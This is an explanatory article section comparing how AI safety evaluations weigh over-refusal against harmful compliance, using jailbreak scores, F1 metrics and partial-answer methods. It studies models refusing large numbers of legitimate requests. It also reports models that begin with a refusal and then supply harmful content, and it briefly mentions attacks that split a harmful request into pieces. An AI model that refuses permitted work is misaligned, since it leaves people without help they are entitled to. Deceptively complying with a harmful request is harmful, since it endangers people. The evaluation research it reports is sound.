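A larger test in October has the same limit. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five of more than 130 models failed it. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. The first rule is so strict that, on a hypothetical test with 200 mass-casualty questions, a model with an independent one-in-200 chance of fully answering each would fail about 63% of the time.

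Llama 3.1 8B shows that a model can refuse plainly worded harmful requests and still handle legitimate ones well. It scored 97 in the October test (Kitson, 2026, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*), and *aiXamine* gives it 90.3 for handling legitimate requests. It is weaker against disguised harmful requests, as its poor score against known jailbreaks showed.

### A million requests

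As a hypothetical example of how the two kinds of error add up, suppose two models each receive the same million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests answered | 5% | 12% |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | 33% | 4% |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 12 |
| Legitimate requests refused | About 330,000 | About 40,000 |

Judged by failure rate alone, A is more than twice as safe as B. It prevents seven more harmful answers, but it also refuses about 290,000 more legitimate requests, roughly 41,000 for each harmful answer prevented. Refusing that many requests to stop one insulting message would be absurd, but many people would accept it if each of the seven answers could help someone kill thousands of people.

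The number of refusals per harmful answer prevented also depends on what people usually ask. The 33% resembles a result from *aiXamine*, whose over-refusal tests use requests that sound dangerous, and most everyday requests don't. If only 1% of the legitimate requests sound dangerous, and A refuses 33% of those, B refuses 4%, and neither refuses any of the others, then A refuses about 3,300 legitimate requests and B about 400. That works out to about 410 refusals per harmful answer prevented, a hundredth of the first estimate, with no change to either model.

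Refused users may also switch to an altered copy of the model that refuses almost nothing. Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face advertising models without safeguards. Nobody knows how many of their users were first refused unreasonably by another model, but over-refusal gives people with harmless aims a reason to use these copies, which helps keep the copies in circulation.

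### Reading both measures at once

Some researchers combine the two errors into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses

recall = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

precision = harmful requests refused ÷ all requests refused

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, model A would have a recall of 95%, a precision of 74% and an F1 of 0.83. Model B's F1 would be 0.92. But precision depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Among the million requests, only about 0.03% of A's refusals and 0.2% of B's would be of harmful requests. An F1 from a balanced test is useful for comparing training methods, but it is a poor guide to what users will experience.

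The paper compares its own method with two earlier ones, SafeChain and R2D, on open-weight models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The new method, which has a reasoning model decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, had the highest F1 on every model. It still refused a noticeable number of harmless requests in some settings.

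Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index on 1 December that also scores both harmful compliance and refusal of legitimate requests. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Anyone building such an index must judge how much each error matters. A simple average, for example, would give 50 out of 100 both to a model that refuses everything and to one that refuses nothing.

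Keeping the two rates separate is safer. A new model that answers fewer harmful requests and refuses no more legitimate ones has improved, whatever weight one gives to each rate. If one rate improves and the other worsens, readers can decide whether the developer made a reasonable trade-off.

### Answering part of a request

A model can answer part of a request instead of refusing all of it. If someone asks about a poison, the model could explain its symptoms and how to get treatment without explaining how to obtain it or give it to someone. That would give a worried parent most of what they needed and a poisoner very little. Partial answers are attractive for requests whose harm depends on purpose, mainly because the model can do this without guessing who is asking.

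The best evidence for partial answers among the open-weight experiments comes from AdvGame, which rewarded models for giving them. Qwen became much harder to jailbreak with few extra refusals, but Llama began to refuse far more harmless requests, so the reward doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal. The training also changed several other things, so the results don't isolate the effect of partial answers.

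Partial answers can fail too. In the terrorism pilot, 15% of responses began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. An attacker can also ask for the pieces separately, as in some of Cisco's conversational attacks. And if a partial answer leaves out the part a toxicologist needs, it is no more useful to them than a refusal.

Partial answers also make results harder to score. A judge that recognises only compliance and refusal has to count a partial answer as one or the other, although it may be the best response available. Reflection, for example, counts redirected and refused requests together in its results for Beam. To give credit for partial answers, a tester has to grade how much dangerous detail each one contains and how much it helps a legitimate user.

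### Open models that have improved on both

At least one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, has improved on both measures over Gemma 2. Compared with its immediate predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, it scored 25.6 points higher against jailbreaks but 9.3 points lower on legitimate requests. The tradeoff was much worse for the small Gemma 4 E4B, which scored only 3.7 points higher against jailbreaks than Gemma 3 4B and 17.7 points lower on legitimate requests.

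Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 8.6 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B at resisting jailbreaks and did no worse on legitimate requests, although it is still easy to jailbreak.

Qwen3.5-27B beats gpt-oss-120b on both measures, so gpt-oss's jailbreak resistance probably did not require its extreme caution on OR-Bench. However, Qwen did worse on the ordinary safety tests, mostly because of low scores on two of the nine. The limit on response length may also have inflated Qwen's jailbreak score.

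Some over-refusal may be fairly easy to remove without retraining. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, words that would begin a proper answer are usually still among its likely next words. The paper's method adjusts the probability of refusal words as the model writes. On average across five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. People who run an open-weight model themselves could apply the method, and unlike most safeguards, it gives legitimate users a reason to do so.
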